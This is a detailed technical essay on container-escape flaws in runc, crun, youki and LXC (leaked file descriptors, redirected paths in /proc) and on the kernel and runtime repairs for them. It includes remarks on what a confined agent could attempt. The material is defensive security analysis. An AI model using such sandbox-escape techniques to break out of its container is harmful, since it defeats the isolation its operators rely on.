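The flaw has its own CVE number in Apache Mesos, a system for running workloads across a cluster. Gilbert Song and Jie Yu found it by following the runc report, and Alex R (2019) announced it in *CVE-2019-0204* on 23 March, 40 days after runc's disclosure. A malicious Docker image that ran as root could overwrite the host's copy of either the Mesos helper that starts containers or the Mesos program that runs commands. The advisory lists versions 1.4.0 to 1.7.0 as affected, and older ones as possibly affected. The developers fixed the flaw in 1.4.3, 1.5.3, 1.6.2, 1.7.2 and 1.8.0.

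systemd-nspawn, the container tool that comes with the systemd service manager, appeared to be safe. After talking to its developers, Sarai put this down to its different way of attaching to a container, but did not describe the difference.

### Whether the kernel still refuses writes to running programs

The kernel's block on writing to a running program's file delayed the attack on runc but didn't prevent it, and Brauner removed the block in Linux 6.11 in 2024. His commit message used CVE-2019-5736 as the main example of how little the block protected, saying it made such attacks "minimally harder". It also didn't cover shared libraries. The check caused failures in harmless programs too. If one thread wrote a new program file while another thread forked, the child process could briefly hold the file open for writing, and the kernel would then refuse to run the program.

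The removal broke the mold linker, which developers use to build programs. When its output file already existed, mold tried to overwrite it, and created a new file only if the kernel refused. On the new kernels, it overwrote running programs, which then crashed. Mold's author, Rui Ueyama, reported this in October 2024. On 27 November, Brauner (2024) offered to restore the refusal in *mold linker depends on ETXTBSY, but open(2) no longer returns it*, and Torvalds (2024) agreed in the same thread less than four hours later. Brauner's restoration also went into the stable releases of Linux 6.12.

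The kernel still refuses writes to a running program, with one exception. Since Linux 6.14, a patch by Amir Goldstein has allowed them if a service is watching the file in order to fill in its contents on demand, as some systems do with very large programs. The Linux kernel's *CVE-2026-74486* (2026), published on 15 August, fixes a mismatch between the refusal and this exception in versions up to 7.2, so both were still in force then. Dixit's patch *binfmt_misc* (2026) addresses a related mistake that left files unwritable after the kernel should have released them.

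Kernel developers don't treat the kernel's refusal to allow writes to a running program's file as a security guarantee. *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* (Salaün, 2025) proposed letting programs request the same protection for other files, such as scripts, but Brauner rejected the idea because the mechanism already caused too many failures. Sarai (2025) added that the mechanism does not always block writes and that there had been fairly trivial ways around it. Sarai also thought a running program would not see such writes, though the crashes Ueyama reported suggest that it can.

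runc's sealed copy does not depend on the refusal, because the seals forbid writing at any time. LXC's resistance to malicious images did depend on it, as did LXD's protection while its service was running. On a Linux 6.11 host, a long-running monitor would no longer have kept a privileged container from writing to the monitor's program file.

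## Setting the working directory and closing inherited files

The sealed copy protects only runc's own program on the host. CVE-2024-21626 let containers reach the host's other files. From version 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11, runc mistakenly passed runc init an open descriptor for the host directory `/sys/fs/cgroup`. If the path of a container's working directory led through that descriptor, runc init entered a directory on the host and started the container's program there, because it never checked whether the directory was inside the container.

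Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk found the flaw in the week of 20 November 2023. According to *Leaky Vessels* (Smith, 2024), Snyk reported it to Docker on 11 December along with three others, and Docker asked Snyk the next day to forward it to runc's maintainers. Snyk calls the four flaws "Leaky Vessels." The other three are in BuildKit, the program Docker uses to build images, and have different causes. *‘Leaky Vessels’ Docker Vulnerabilities Found in Many Cloud Environments* (Nisimi, 2024) lists them as CVE-2024-23651, CVE-2024-23652 and CVE-2024-23653.

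Two runc maintainers, lifubang and Aleksa Sarai, then developed more damaging versions of McNamara's attack. The maintainers sent patches to vendors on 17 January 2024. Two weeks later, Sarai (2024, *runc*) publicly announced the flaw and the fixed version, 1.1.12.

### A leak that came from a safety measure

Programs set limits on memory and processor time by writing to files under `/sys/fs/cgroup`, so runc has to open files there for every container. After the 2019 flaw, Sarai worked on a new system call, openat2, which lets a program restrict how the kernel resolves a path, for instance by telling it to refuse magic links. Linux added the call in version 5.6.

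When runc's developers adopted openat2 for the control-group files, they had runc open the top directory once and keep the descriptor for later lookups to start from. The code requested close-on-exec for every file it opened below that directory, but not for the directory itself. *cgroup* (Sarai, 2024) added the missing flag to the call that opens the directory. In a follow-up message on 2 February, Sarai said it was somewhat ironic that the switch to openat2 had caused one of the leaks.

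runc had opened the directory with O_PATH, which rules out reading and writing but still lets a process enter the directory.

The same mistake was mostly harmless in runc's development version, where the directory happened to have a lower descriptor number. Go's library reused that number for a file it was deliberately passing to runc init, so the directory was gone before runc init could use it. Attackers could exploit the leak consistently only in the 1.1 series, which most people were running.

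### Why changing the root directory did not help

After runc init changes its root directory, it can still enter a directory outside the container by using a path that passes through a descriptor opened earlier. According to the maintainers' advisory, *runc vulnerable to container breakout through process.cwd trickery and leaked fds* (OSV, 2024), runc's developers had assumed it could not. Their assumption holds for paths that the kernel looks up from the root.

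The kernel keeps a process's root directory, working directory and open descriptors as separate references. Changing the root replaces the first and also moves the working directory of any process whose working directory was exactly the old root. It does not change open descriptors, so a descriptor for a directory still refers to that same directory afterwards.

Detaching the old root does not prevent the escape either. runc opened `/sys/fs/cgroup` on the host before runc init had its own mount namespace, so the descriptor belongs to the host's set of mounts. Detaching the old root removes only runc init's copy of that set. The leaked directory still has all its parents on the host, and a process can follow them up to the host's root directory.

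runc marked its remaining descriptors close-on-exec before starting the container's program, and the kernel closed them at execve. This did not help because runc init had already entered its working directory. The working directory is a separate reference that keeps the host directory in use after the descriptor that led there has closed, so Snyk's *Vulnerability* (2024) describes the flaw as one of ordering.

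The container's program could therefore start with no leaked descriptors and still have a working directory on the host. An attacker in 2016 had to reach runc init during a short interval, but this attack did not depend on timing, because the process carried the reference into the container. Turning off the dumpable flag could not prevent this, because runc init was following one of its own links.

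### Four variants of the attack

The advisory describes four attacks, which differ in who prepares them and in what they achieve.

| Attack | Who prepares it | What someone on the host must do | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | author of a malicious image | start a container from the image | container's program can use host files | 8.2 |
| 2 | process already in the container | use runc exec with a working directory the attacker can predict | process in the container can use host files | 7.2 |
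| 3a | author of a malicious image | start a container from the image | attacker overwrites a host program | 8.6 |
| 3b | process already in the container | use runc exec to run a program the attacker has replaced | attacker overwrites a host program | 8.2 |

McNamara found attack 1. An image's author controls its file tree and can make an ordinary-looking directory name a symbolic link to one of runc's descriptors. Someone who starts a container with that name as its working directory sees nothing odd in the configuration. An administrator who deliberately set the working directory to the descriptor would harm only their own machine, and the advisory does not count that as an exploit.

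The attacker has to guess the descriptor's number, which depends on the order in which runc opens its files, but this is not much of an obstacle. *Another runc container breakout* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that the researcher Mohit Gupta needed about four attempts.

Building an image can also trigger the attack. Docker runs build commands in temporary containers, and the build instructions can set the working directory for those containers. An image can also contain instructions that Docker carries out only when someone builds another image on top of it, so a developer who builds on a malicious base image can trigger the attack without running the finished image. According to the advisory, anyone with the right to start a container on Docker or Kubernetes can carry out the attack remotely, and the flaw can be considered critical there.

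Sarai adapted the attack for a process already inside a container. In attack 2, that process replaces a directory with a link to the leaked descriptor and waits for someone to use runc exec with that directory as the working directory. The new process then starts with its working directory on the host's filesystem. After the new process calls execve, its dumpable flag is on again, and the attacker's process can follow the link to the new process's working directory and reach the host's files. The attacker doesn't need to control the program that the administrator runs.

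Attack 2 works only if the administrator chooses a working directory other than the default and the attacker knows which one. By default, runc exec uses the container's root directory, which nobody can replace with a link. If the program to be run is below the chosen directory, runc exec usually fails, because replacing the directory makes the program impossible to find.

lifubang found attack 3a, and Sarai adapted it into 3b. Both use the leaked descriptor in the path of the program instead of the path of the working directory. The kernel then starts a program from the host inside the container, and its link in `/proc` leads to the host's file, which the attacker can overwrite as in 2019. runc's sealed copy is no defence, because it stands in only for runc's own file. An attacker could choose a shell or some other program that root on the host was likely to run soon.

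### Why the lower scores can mislead

The maintainers considered attacks 2 and 3b more dangerous in practice than their scores indicate. All four attacks are scored as requiring user interaction, and the scoring system assumes that an attacker can persuade someone to run a malicious image. The scores don't reflect that attacks 2 and 3b require much less, only that someone uses runc exec normally on a container where the attacker already has a process.

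Attack 3b scores lower than 3a only because it requires a process in the container, which counts as needing low privileges, while supplying an image, as in 3a, counts as needing none. Attack 2 loses further points because its complexity is rated "high".

I think the maintainers have the order right for anyone who uses containers to confine untrusted code. Attack 2 requires untrusted code in the container, but these hosts already run such code, so the requirement is no real hurdle and refusing to run unknown images doesn't help. The complexity of attack 2 also depends on how commands are usually run. A harness that sets the same working directory for each command lets the attacker predict that directory, the one piece of information they wouldn't get from an administrator who runs commands only occasionally.

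### Checking the final directory

runc 1.1.12 contains four repairs. In the first, which lifubang helped to develop, runc init asks the kernel for the path of its working directory after entering it. Sarai (2024), in *init*, explains that Linux already recognises the dangerous case. If the directory lies outside the root of the process's mount namespace, the kernel puts the word "(unreachable)" in front of the path. The standard C library and Go both turn that into an error, and runc init stops when it gets one. It also stops if the call fails for any other reason or returns a path that doesn't start at the root.

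This check is robust because it tests which directory runc ended up in, and no other process can move runc afterwards. runc therefore doesn't have to inspect the path for links or work out what the container's code might have rearranged before or during the lookup.

Go's usual function for finding the working directory first reads an environment variable and compares it with the current directory, which can fail if the container's user has no access to that directory. Sarai therefore used a lower-level function that gets the path directly from the kernel. The check can also conflict with seccomp filters. Unless a container has an option that stops its processes from gaining privileges, runc loads the filter before it makes the check, so a filter that forbids the system call for getting the working directory now keeps the container from starting. The developers had to rewrite two of runc's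 own tests that used this call as their example of a forbidden one.

The check stops attacks 1 and 2 even if runc leaks a host directory again. It has no effect on attacks 3a and 3b, because their working directory can be an ordinary one.

### Closing internal files before the program starts

To stop attacks 3a and 3b, the maintainers had to make sure that no path to a program could pass through one of runc's files. Checking the path would not have been enough, because a script can name another file as its interpreter. The 2019 proposal to compare program files failed for the same reason.

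Sarai had hoped openat2 would help here, because a program can open a file under openat2's restrictions and then ask the kernel to run exactly that file. But Sarai found that this is still unsafe, because the kernel then opens interpreters, and the program's loader opens shared libraries, without those restrictions. Sarai thought the system call for running an open file might need its own restrictions, but had not started on them as of February 2024.

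The only complete defence left was to have nothing open. A second patch, Sarai's *init* (2024), makes runc init close every descriptor immediately before execve, except those it is deliberately passing to the container. Marking descriptors close-on-exec would close them too late, because the kernel looks up the program before it closes them.

Sarai called this part "particularly hairy to fix". The difficulty came from Go, whose programs usually handle files through objects that store a descriptor number. If runc closes the descriptor without updating the object, the kernel may assign the same number to the next file, and the object then operates on the wrong file. runc therefore closes everything at the last possible moment and does no more work with files afterwards.

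Even then, runc init has to leave a few descriptors open. Go's scheduler uses them to wait for input and output, and the program can crash if they are closed. runc identifies them by calling an internal Go function that outside programs are not supposed to use, because, as Sarai noted in a code comment, there is no other reliable way. Leaving these descriptors open does little harm, because they don't lead to any directory and the kernel can't run them as programs.

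The first version of the patch, written on 2 January, made another exception for the log pipe. Sarai reasoned that nobody can execute a pipe and that an attacker has little influence over the messages in it. By 20 January, Sarai had noticed that runc closes this pipe before execve anyway, and removed the exception in another patch titled *init* (2024). The old test for the pipe was also suspect because it did not handle a file that was already closed.

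runc's development version needed the repair less. It had runc-dmz, the small intermediate program, and the kernel closed runc's marked descriptors when it started that program, before anyone looked up the container's own. The developers later removed runc-dmz, so current releases depend on closing the files explicitly.

By itself, this fix stops attacks 3a and 3b but not attacks 1 and 2, in which runc init enters the host directory before closing the descriptor.

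### Fixing the leak and marking all other files

The third fix corrects the specific leaks. Sarai added the close-on-exec flag to `/sys/fs/cgroup` and put the directory in a Go file object, so that Go closes it if setup fails halfway. The release also includes an earlier fix for some other files that runc had left open. Sarai considered opening a detached copy of the mount instead of the real directory, but judged that the benefit probably didn't justify the loss of performance.

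Removing the leaks stops all four attacks, but a new leak would make them possible again. The history of this leak gives little reason to trust that nobody will introduce another. It entered the code through a security improvement written by people who knew what had happened in 2016 and 2019, and it remained in releases until a researcher outside the project found it.

In the fourth repair, Sarai made runc mark every file descriptor except standard input, output and error as close-on-exec before launching runc init, whether or not the code that opened the file had set the flag. runc init still receives the files that runc passes on purpose, but a developer can no longer leak a new file into it just by forgetting the flag.

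In programs that use runc's code as a library, the change could mark files unrelated to containers. Sarai answered that those files should already have been marked, for the same security reasons.

In 1.1.12, runc listed `/proc/self/fd` and marked the descriptors one at a time in a loop. The Linux system call close_range can close or mark a whole range of descriptors at once. In Debian's package of runc 1.3.3, *utils_unix.go* shows that runc now tries close_range first and falls back to the loop if the call fails.

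| Repair | Attacks it stops alone | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check the final directory | 1 and 2 | path of a program leads through a leaked descriptor |
| Close internal files just before execve | 3a and 3b | runc init has already entered a host directory |
| Fix the known leaks | all four | runc has a leak that nobody has found |
| Mark other files before launching runc init | all four, for this leak | runc passes a host directory on purpose, or runc init opens one itself |

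The first two repairs together cover all four attacks, regardless of which files are open. The last two make it less likely that the first two will be needed.

### Descriptors before and after the repair

The next table shows a container from start to finish under the last vulnerable version and the first fixed one, assuming the caller passes no extra files.

| Moment | Object | runc 1.1.11 | runc 1.1.12 |
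|---|---|---|---|
| runc launches runc init | host's `/sys/fs/cgroup` | **open in runc init** | closed by the kernel |
| root directory changes | host's `/sys/fs/cgroup` | **still open, still on the host** | absent |
| runc init enters a working directory that leads through the leak | working directory | **on the host** | lookup fails and runc stops |
| runc init checks its position | working directory | no check | must be inside the container |
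| kernel looks up the program | host's `/sys/fs/cgroup` | **open, close-on-exec** | absent |
| kernel looks up the program | runc's other internal files | may be open, close-on-exec | closed, except those Go needs |
| container's program runs | descriptors | 0, 1 and 2 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| container's program runs | working directory | **may be on the host** | inside the container |

The row for the finished program's descriptors is the same in both versions. An operator who inspected a running container for leaked descriptors under runc 1.1.11 would have found none, even in a container that had escaped, but the working directory would have shown the escape.

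### Leaks that the developers have found since

runc has continued to leak descriptors. According to runc's changelog, the developers fixed "various file descriptor leaks" in three releases on 27 November 2025 (1.2.9, 1.3.4 and 1.4.0) and added tests meant to detect such leaks as comprehensively as possible. Version 1.4.1, from March 2026, fixed several more that occurred when runc ran into an error.

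The changelog lists all of these as ordinary bugs. It doesn't identify the files involved, and some may never have been useful to an attacker. The general fixes from 2024 are probably also part of why the bugs weren't listed as security problems. Under the old code, a host directory left open by mistake could allow an escape. Now it could do so only if the marking missed it, and then either the directory check or the final closing of files missed it too.

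### What the maintainers found in crun, youki and LXC

The advisory also compares runc with three other runtimes. None of them appeared vulnerable to these attacks, but they lacked the protections that runc was adding. It recommends that every runtime at least check the final working directory, and consider using close_range to mark all other files close-on-exec before launching its equivalent of runc init.

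crun, a runtime written in C that the container tool Podman uses by default, leaked nothing useful in version 1.12. It did not make sure that all its files carried the close-on-exec mark, however, and it did not check the working directory. It also kept any descriptors it received from its caller open until the container's program started. A mistake in the software that calls crun could therefore have opened the way to the same attacks, without any fault in crun.

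crun's developers have since made most of the recommended changes. crun's *NEWS* records that version 1.13 requests close-on-exec whenever crun opens a file. Version 1.14.1, which came out on 8 February 2024, checks that the working directory is inside the container and tries to close all files before starting the program. The first version of that check had a flaw of its own. On 2 May, crun 1.15 replaced it with the comment that the previous check "was not correct". For those twelve weeks, crun's users had less protection than its release notes suggested, although an attacker would still have needed a leak.

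youki, a runtime written in Rust, was closer to trouble. Version 0.3.1 did leak a directory from the host into the process that becomes the container's program. The directory happened to be the container's own file tree, which then became the container's root, so a path through the descriptor ended up inside the container after all. The advisory calls this "pure luck". Had youki's developers left open the directory one level up, the result would have been an escape. Like crun, youki did not check the working directory, and it kept its caller's descriptors open until the program started.

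youki's *Releases* lists a response to the advisory in version 0.3.2, with the remark that the problem was not known to lead directly to vulnerabilities. The same notes show that youki had used close_range "where possible" since version 0.0.3. The maintainers still found its files insufficiently protected, so the call probably came too late to matter for the working directory.

Vulnerability scanners may give a different impression. Snyk's *Container Breakout (Leaky Vessels) Affecting youki package, versions &lt;0.3.2* (2024) rates older versions of youki at 8.6, the same as runc. The entry repeats the description of runc's flaw almost word for word, including the leak of `/sys/fs/cgroup` and the runc version that introduced it. The advisory is the better guide because it is based on an examination of youki itself, which found no working attack, though updating youki was still sensible.

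LXC 5.0.3 didn't appear to leak anything useful either, and comments in its code for entering a container stressed the importance of avoiding leaks. The maintainers found that LXC closed files automatically when the code using them finished, which does not catch every leak at the moment of entering the working directory. It also did not check the directory afterwards. LXC can't copy runc's fourth repair because, unlike runc, it doesn't run its own program again before entering the container, so close-on-exec marks would not take effect until the container's program started. LXC would have to close the files directly.

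### Workarounds and their limits

For operators who could not update at once, the advisory gives three workarounds. None of them prevents all four attacks.

| Workaround | Attacks it prevents | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only the root directory as a working directory | 1 and 2 | 3a and 3b |
| Run only trusted images | 1 and 3a | 2 and 3b |
| Never use runc exec | 2 and 3b | 1 and 3a |

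Restricting the working directory to the root of the file tree works because the kernel does not allow that root to be a symbolic link, but it is awkward for images whose programs expect to start elsewhere. Trusting an image requires trusting the images it builds on, because of what a base image can do during a build. A trusted image also gives little assurance about a container that later downloads or writes untrusted code.

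Only the third workaround addresses attack 3b, because the attacker could have replaced any program that an operator starts with runc exec. This workaround would effectively switch off a system that sends each command into a running container through runc exec, so updating was the only workable option for such systems. Sarai also recommended user namespaces and SELinux, but said that they reduce the effect of an escape and do not always prevent it.

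Snyk published two detection tools, one that watches a running host for suspicious calls and one that searches images and build instructions for suspicious working directories. Neither blocks attacks, and Snyk warned that both would miss some and raise false alarms. Snyk also found no sign of exploitation in the build instructions of frequently used public images, though it said these checks were not exhaustive. In February 2024, Brockmeier had seen no reports of widespread attacks through this or earlier container flaws, but could not tell whether that was because operators took precautions or because the attacks were difficult.

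Docker, containerd, Ubuntu, and the Amazon and Google cloud services all released updates on the day of the announcement. Products that include their own copy of runc took longer, and GitLab's *CVE-2024-21626* (2024) refers to Red Hat updates from as late as 2025.

The runc version number alone does not always show whether a host has the fix. Debian's *CVE-2024-21626* lists fixed packages based on runc 1.1.5 and on 1.0.0-rc93, the release that introduced the leak. Debian's developers patched those older versions without changing the main version number. On distributions that do this, an operator has to compare the full package version with the distributor's security notice.

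## Opening files in a directory tree the container can change

On 5 November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three more container escapes, CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881, none of which involved a leaked descriptor. In each case, an attacker could redirect a path that runc used while it was setting up a container. A mount or write that runc made with its own privileges then reached a sensitive file in `/proc`.

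In the earlier flaws, a container process could reach something on the host through a leaked descriptor or, in 2019, through a magic link. In the 2025 flaws, runc used a path where it should have held a descriptor. The kernel looks up a path again each time it is used, so runc could check one file and then act on another, and closing descriptors sooner would not have prevented this.

Redirected paths are also the more common problem. In *Path Safety “in the Trenches”*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, Sarai (2026) gave an incomplete list of fourteen such vulnerabilities since 2017 in runc and other container software.

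### The files that runc protects in /proc

Some files in `/proc` control the whole machine. The file `/proc/sys/kernel/core_pattern` sets which program the kernel starts when a process crashes, and that program runs on the host as root. Writing to `/proc/sysrq-trigger` can crash the host.

A container needs its own `/proc`, so runc mounts one, then makes the most dangerous parts read-only and hides some other files by mounting something harmless over them. Without these restrictions, the container's root user could write to the dangerous files, unless the container had a user namespace.

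### Three redirected operations

runc hides a file by covering it with a mount of the container's `/dev/null`, a device that discards anything written to it. In CVE-2025-31133, runc did not make sure that `/dev/null` was the real device. If an attacker had replaced it with a symbolic link to a file in `/proc`, runc mounted that file instead and left it writable. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) explains that runc does this after changing the root directory, so the attacker cannot mount ordinary host files this way. Control of `core_pattern`, one of the files in `/proc`, is still enough for a full escape.

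Lei Wang of Huawei found this attack, and lifubang then found a weaker one, in which the attacker deletes `/dev/null`. runc ignored the resulting error and left the file uncovered, so the container could read host information such as the kernel's memory in `/proc/kcore`. It could not write to `core_pattern`, because runc makes that file read-only instead of covering it. GCVE's *GHSA-9493-h29p-rfm2* explains that the developers had meant to tolerate configurations that list nonexistent files, and had not considered that `/dev/null` itself might be missing.

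CVE-2025-52565 is the same mistake in runc's terminal code. If a container has a terminal, runc mounts the terminal's device from `/dev/pts` over `/dev/console`. An attacker who replaced the device with a link could make runc mount a writable file from `/proc` there instead. This flaw dates from version 1.0.0-rc3, while the other two affect every known earlier version.

CVE-2025-52881 concerns writes. Before starting the container's program, runc writes the name of its AppArmor profile or SELinux label to a file under `/proc/self/attr`. In 2019, researchers showed that an attacker could put an ordinary file there, so that the write did nothing and the program ran without its profile. In response, runc's developers made it check that the file belonged to a proc file system.

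That check was too weak because `/proc` contains many other files. An attacker could redirect the write to a harmless one, such as `/proc/self/sched`, and the program would again run without its profile. Redirecting it to `/proc/sysrq-trigger` was worse, because writing even the name of Docker's default profile there would crash the host. runc also writes kernel settings, called sysctls, and whoever configures the container can supply the text it writes. An attacker who redirected such a write to `core_pattern` could escape the container.

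runc already refused to mount things inside `/proc`, but an attacker could get around this rule by changing a link while runc was checking it. lifubang and Tõnis Tiigi found the flaw independently. It did not surprise Sarai, who had described such attacks at conferences as future work and was still preparing a broader defence when the reports arrived.

### Who could carry out the attacks

All three attacks need a new container with custom mounts, and a process that can change files in one of those mounts while runc is working. A process in another container can do this through a shared volume. Tiigi showed that a Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building an image, is enough, because Docker's builder can run several steps at once with shared mounts.

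An agent confined to one running container therefore has less opportunity here than in the 2024 attacks through runc exec, unless its harness later starts another container that mounts the same files. An agent allowed to build images has everything it needs to attempt the attack.

Sarai scored each flaw 7.3 out of 10 from runc's own point of view, and expected much higher scores for systems like Docker and Kubernetes that accept requests over a network. The usual protections work unevenly:

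| Protection | CVE-2025-31133 (hidden files) | CVE-2025-52565 (terminal) | CVE-2025-52881 (redirected writes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespace that excludes the host's root | blocks writes | blocks writes | not listed as a protection |
| Ordinary user in the container, with no way to become root | blocks writes | blocks writes | not listed as a protection |
| Default AppArmor profile | blocks writes | no help | no reliable help |
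| Default SELinux policy | no help | should block writes | no reliable help |
| runc itself running without root | blocks writes, through its user namespace | blocks writes, through its user namespace | blocks the escape |

The AppArmor and SELinux entries for the first two flaws hold only if the attacker cannot also use CVE-2025-52881, which can remove the profile or label. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, recommended user namespaces and non-root users against all three flaws. That advice is too optimistic for redirected writes, because runc makes them itself, whatever user the container's program will run as.

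### Restricting a lookup with openat2

The remedy is for the runtime to open a trusted directory once, check that it is the right one, and look up everything below it from that descriptor. Ordinary system calls can start a lookup from a descriptor too, but a symbolic link can still lead them elsewhere. With openat2, the program can tell the kernel what to refuse along the way. The Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* lists these restrictions, among others:

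| Restriction | Effect on the lookup |
|---|---|
| RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | treats the starting directory as the root, so absolute links and `..` stay inside it |
| RESOLVE_BENEATH | fails if any part of the path leads outside the starting directory |
| RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS | fails at a magic link |
| RESOLVE_NO_XDEV | fails if the path crosses into another mount |

The first two currently refuse magic links as well. Because that may change, the manual advises programs to request RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS explicitly.

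For most files in a container, `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` is enough. Code in the container may still redirect the runtime, but only to another file in the container's own tree. In `/proc`, the runtime must open the exact file it intended, because the dangerous files are in the same tree. Sarai drew this distinction in earlier conference slides, *making procfs safe*.

Sarai's FOSDEM slides show how to write an AppArmor profile name safely to `/proc/self/attr/exec`. The unsafe program opens that full path and writes to it. The safe one works in four steps:

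1. It opens `/proc` with O_PATH.
2. It checks the file system's type and the directory's inode number (the number that identifies a file within its file system). Together these confirm that it has the top directory of a real proc file system.
3. It calls openat2 from that descriptor to open `self/attr/exec`, with RESOLVE_BENEATH and RESOLVE_NO_XDEV.
4. It writes the profile name through the descriptor it gets back.

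The second step detects whether an attacker has mounted a fake directory over `/proc`. If the attacker has mounted another file over `exec`, the kernel refuses the lookup because it crosses a mount. The program doesn't use the path again after the third step, so later changes to the path don't matter.

Magic links need more care, because runtimes sometimes have to follow one on purpose. For instance, a program can turn an O_PATH descriptor into a readable one by opening its link in `/proc/thread-self/fd`. The restrictions above block this, since the link leads out of `/proc`. The program can instead use openat2 to reach the link's directory, check that nothing is mounted over the link, and then open it with an ordinary call. But an attacker could still mount something over the link after the check and before the program opens it.

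Sarai addresses this by creating a private `/proc` with Linux's newer mount calls. This copy is not attached to any file tree, so the attacker has no path for mounting anything over its contents. Since Linux 6.12, the kernel also refuses most mounts over magic links.

### What runc changed

runc's maintainers released more than 20 patches together, because the repairs for the three flaws overlapped. runc now verifies that `/dev/null` is the null device by checking its device number, which is fixed on Linux. For a terminal, it asks the kernel for the device through a descriptor it already holds, without looking up a path in `/dev/pts`. It creates the places for mounts through descriptors, and uses the safe method for writes to `/proc`.

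Much of this code comes from pathrs-lite, a Go version of Sarai's library libpathrs. The library still works on old kernels by imitating openat2, but with weaker protection. The libpathrs documentation recommends at least Linux 5.6, and ideally 6.8.

The stricter lookups also caused failures. If another process renames or mounts something while openat2 is following `..`, the kernel may be unable to rule out an escape, in which case it returns an error. runc retried up to 32 times, then stopped with the message "possible attack detected". On busy machines, this sometimes kept harmless containers from starting. Sarai put the worst failure rate at around 3%, with constant renames running on all 16 cores of a laptop. After adding more retries and a time limit, Sarai saw no failures in over 50,000 tests.

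The private `/proc` also caused a problem with AppArmor, which identifies files by path. Because the private copy isn't mounted anywhere, AppArmor treated a file under `/proc/sys` as if it were under `/sys`, and its rules for containers nested inside LXC blocked the write.

In January 2026, Sarai still planned to examine all of runc's path-based code more closely and to move its remaining mount code to the newer calls, so that runc could hide files in a single step.

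### More descriptors to close

This remedy requires the runtime to hold more descriptors, some of which would be useful to an attacker. The 2024 leak, which came from runc's switch to openat2, had already shown the danger.

A descriptor for a private `/proc` with no hidden or read-only files is particularly dangerous to leak. *package procfs*, the documentation for the part of pathrs-lite that handles `/proc`, tells programmers to close such a descriptor as soon as possible and never let it reach a container. Even one open directory inside that `/proc` can expose the rest, as in the 2024 attack.

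libpathrs reduces the risk by using a limited copy of `/proc` where it can. Since Linux 5.8, a program can create a `/proc` that contains only the process directories, without `core_pattern` or the other global files. libpathrs keeps this copy open for reuse and opens a full one only for operations that need it. On older kernels, it keeps no copy open between operations, which can make it slower.

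According to OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025), LXC does all its work through the host's `/proc`, so it is probably not vulnerable to redirected writes. runc had instead used the container's `/proc` to avoid attacks like the one in 2016, but this left it working in a tree that the container could change.

runc's way of managing the trade-off seems sound, provided the general repairs of 2024 stay in place, since they limit what any forgotten descriptor can do. runc's tests also look for leaks now, and they are strict enough to have influenced the library. libpathrs' *pathrs 0.2.4* describes a change to close a `/proc` descriptor sooner, because the tests could mistake the short delay for a leak.

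The two kinds of flaw can combine. In a patch message preserved in AlmaLinux's *0001 1.3.0 CVEs mega patch.patch*, Sarai describes how a container could replace a terminal device with a link through one of runc's leaked descriptors, so that runc exec opens a device on the host. runc now checks the device before using it, which Sarai describes as a precaution.

### Advisories since November 2025

youki had close counterparts of two of the runc flaws, published on the same day. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62161* (2025) describes how youki did check `/dev/null` for symbolic links, but left a gap between the check and the mount. In GitLab's *CVE-2025-62596* (2025), youki accepted any destination in `/proc` for an AppArmor write, just as runc had. youki fixed both in version 0.5.7.

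runc's next path flaw followed on 13 June 2026. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, explains that an image could make `/dev` a symbolic link to a directory on the host. runc's code for mounting `/dev` kept the lookup inside the container, but the code that ran next built an ordinary path and followed the link out. This happened before runc changed the root directory, so host directories were still visible. runc could then delete a file named `ptmx` there, or create up to six links with fixed names and targets. Docker users were safe because Docker puts its own layer over the image's `/dev`, but users of Podman or containerd with runc were not. The repair makes these operations start from a descriptor for the container's root.

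Someone using the name "Davias" reported the flaw first. An unreleased Anthropic model also found it, and the security firm Ada Logics passed that report to the maintainers on 16 April. The model and Ada Logics rated its severity high, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6 · opencontainers/runc*, partly because an attacker might delete the host's `/dev/ptmx` and stop new terminals from opening. Sarai scored it only 3.3 out of 10. The lower rating is more convincing, because Sarai found that runc stops with an error before deleting that file, and Anthropic's test had used an ordinary directory instead.

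crun had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-47766, which Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026052778* (2026) describes as letting a local user create device files and links outside the container's tree. Version 1.28 fixes it. Debian's *CVE-2026-47766* calls the issue minor and lists the crun packages in Debian 12 and 13 as still vulnerable.

Another crun flaw from 2026, which belongs to neither kind, made versions 1.19 to 1.26 misread a request to run a command as user 1 and run it as root, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-30892*. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-30892* specifies that this is root inside the container, so the flaw isn't an escape. But it removes the protection that running as an ordinary user gives against several of the attacks above.

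The same mistake with paths occurs in software that isolates code with virtual machines. Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes on macOS, published in September with a severity score of 9.4. A file server on the host reopened a deleted file by its stored path and followed a link that code in the sandbox had placed along that path.

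## Limiting what a leaked descriptor is worth

runc's history gives operators reason to expect another leak. How much harm it does depends on the checks that the kernel still makes when code in the container reopens a leaked file or opens anything below a leaked directory. In a default Docker container, root passes nearly all of them because it is also the host's root. Operators can change that by giving the process a different identity on the host, or leave it as root and restrict what it may do.

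### User namespaces

A user namespace translates user and group IDs. In an example from Brauner's *Runtimes And the Curse of the Privileged Container*, user 0 in the container is user 100000 on the host, user 1 is user 100001, and so on. According to the Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)*, the kernel in effect converts the IDs of both the process and the file to their host values before comparing them. The container's root therefore owns only host files that belong to user 100000.

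Root can usually access files it doesn't own, because capabilities such as CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE let it bypass file permissions. Inside a user namespace, that capability works only on files whose owner and group are both mapped there. In Brauner's example, the host's root user isn't mapped, so the capability doesn't work on files that user owns.

None of this helps unless the mapping leaves out the host's root. Brauner also describes a mapping that shifts every ID except 0. A container with that mapping has a user namespace, but its root is still the host's root.

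The kernel makes this comparison when a process opens a file, so if a runtime leaked a file that was already open for writing, user 100000 could write to it no matter who owned it. Two of the three runc flaws exposed a directory instead, and in the third, from 2019, the attacker had to reopen runc's program file.

### What user 100000 could do with a leaked directory

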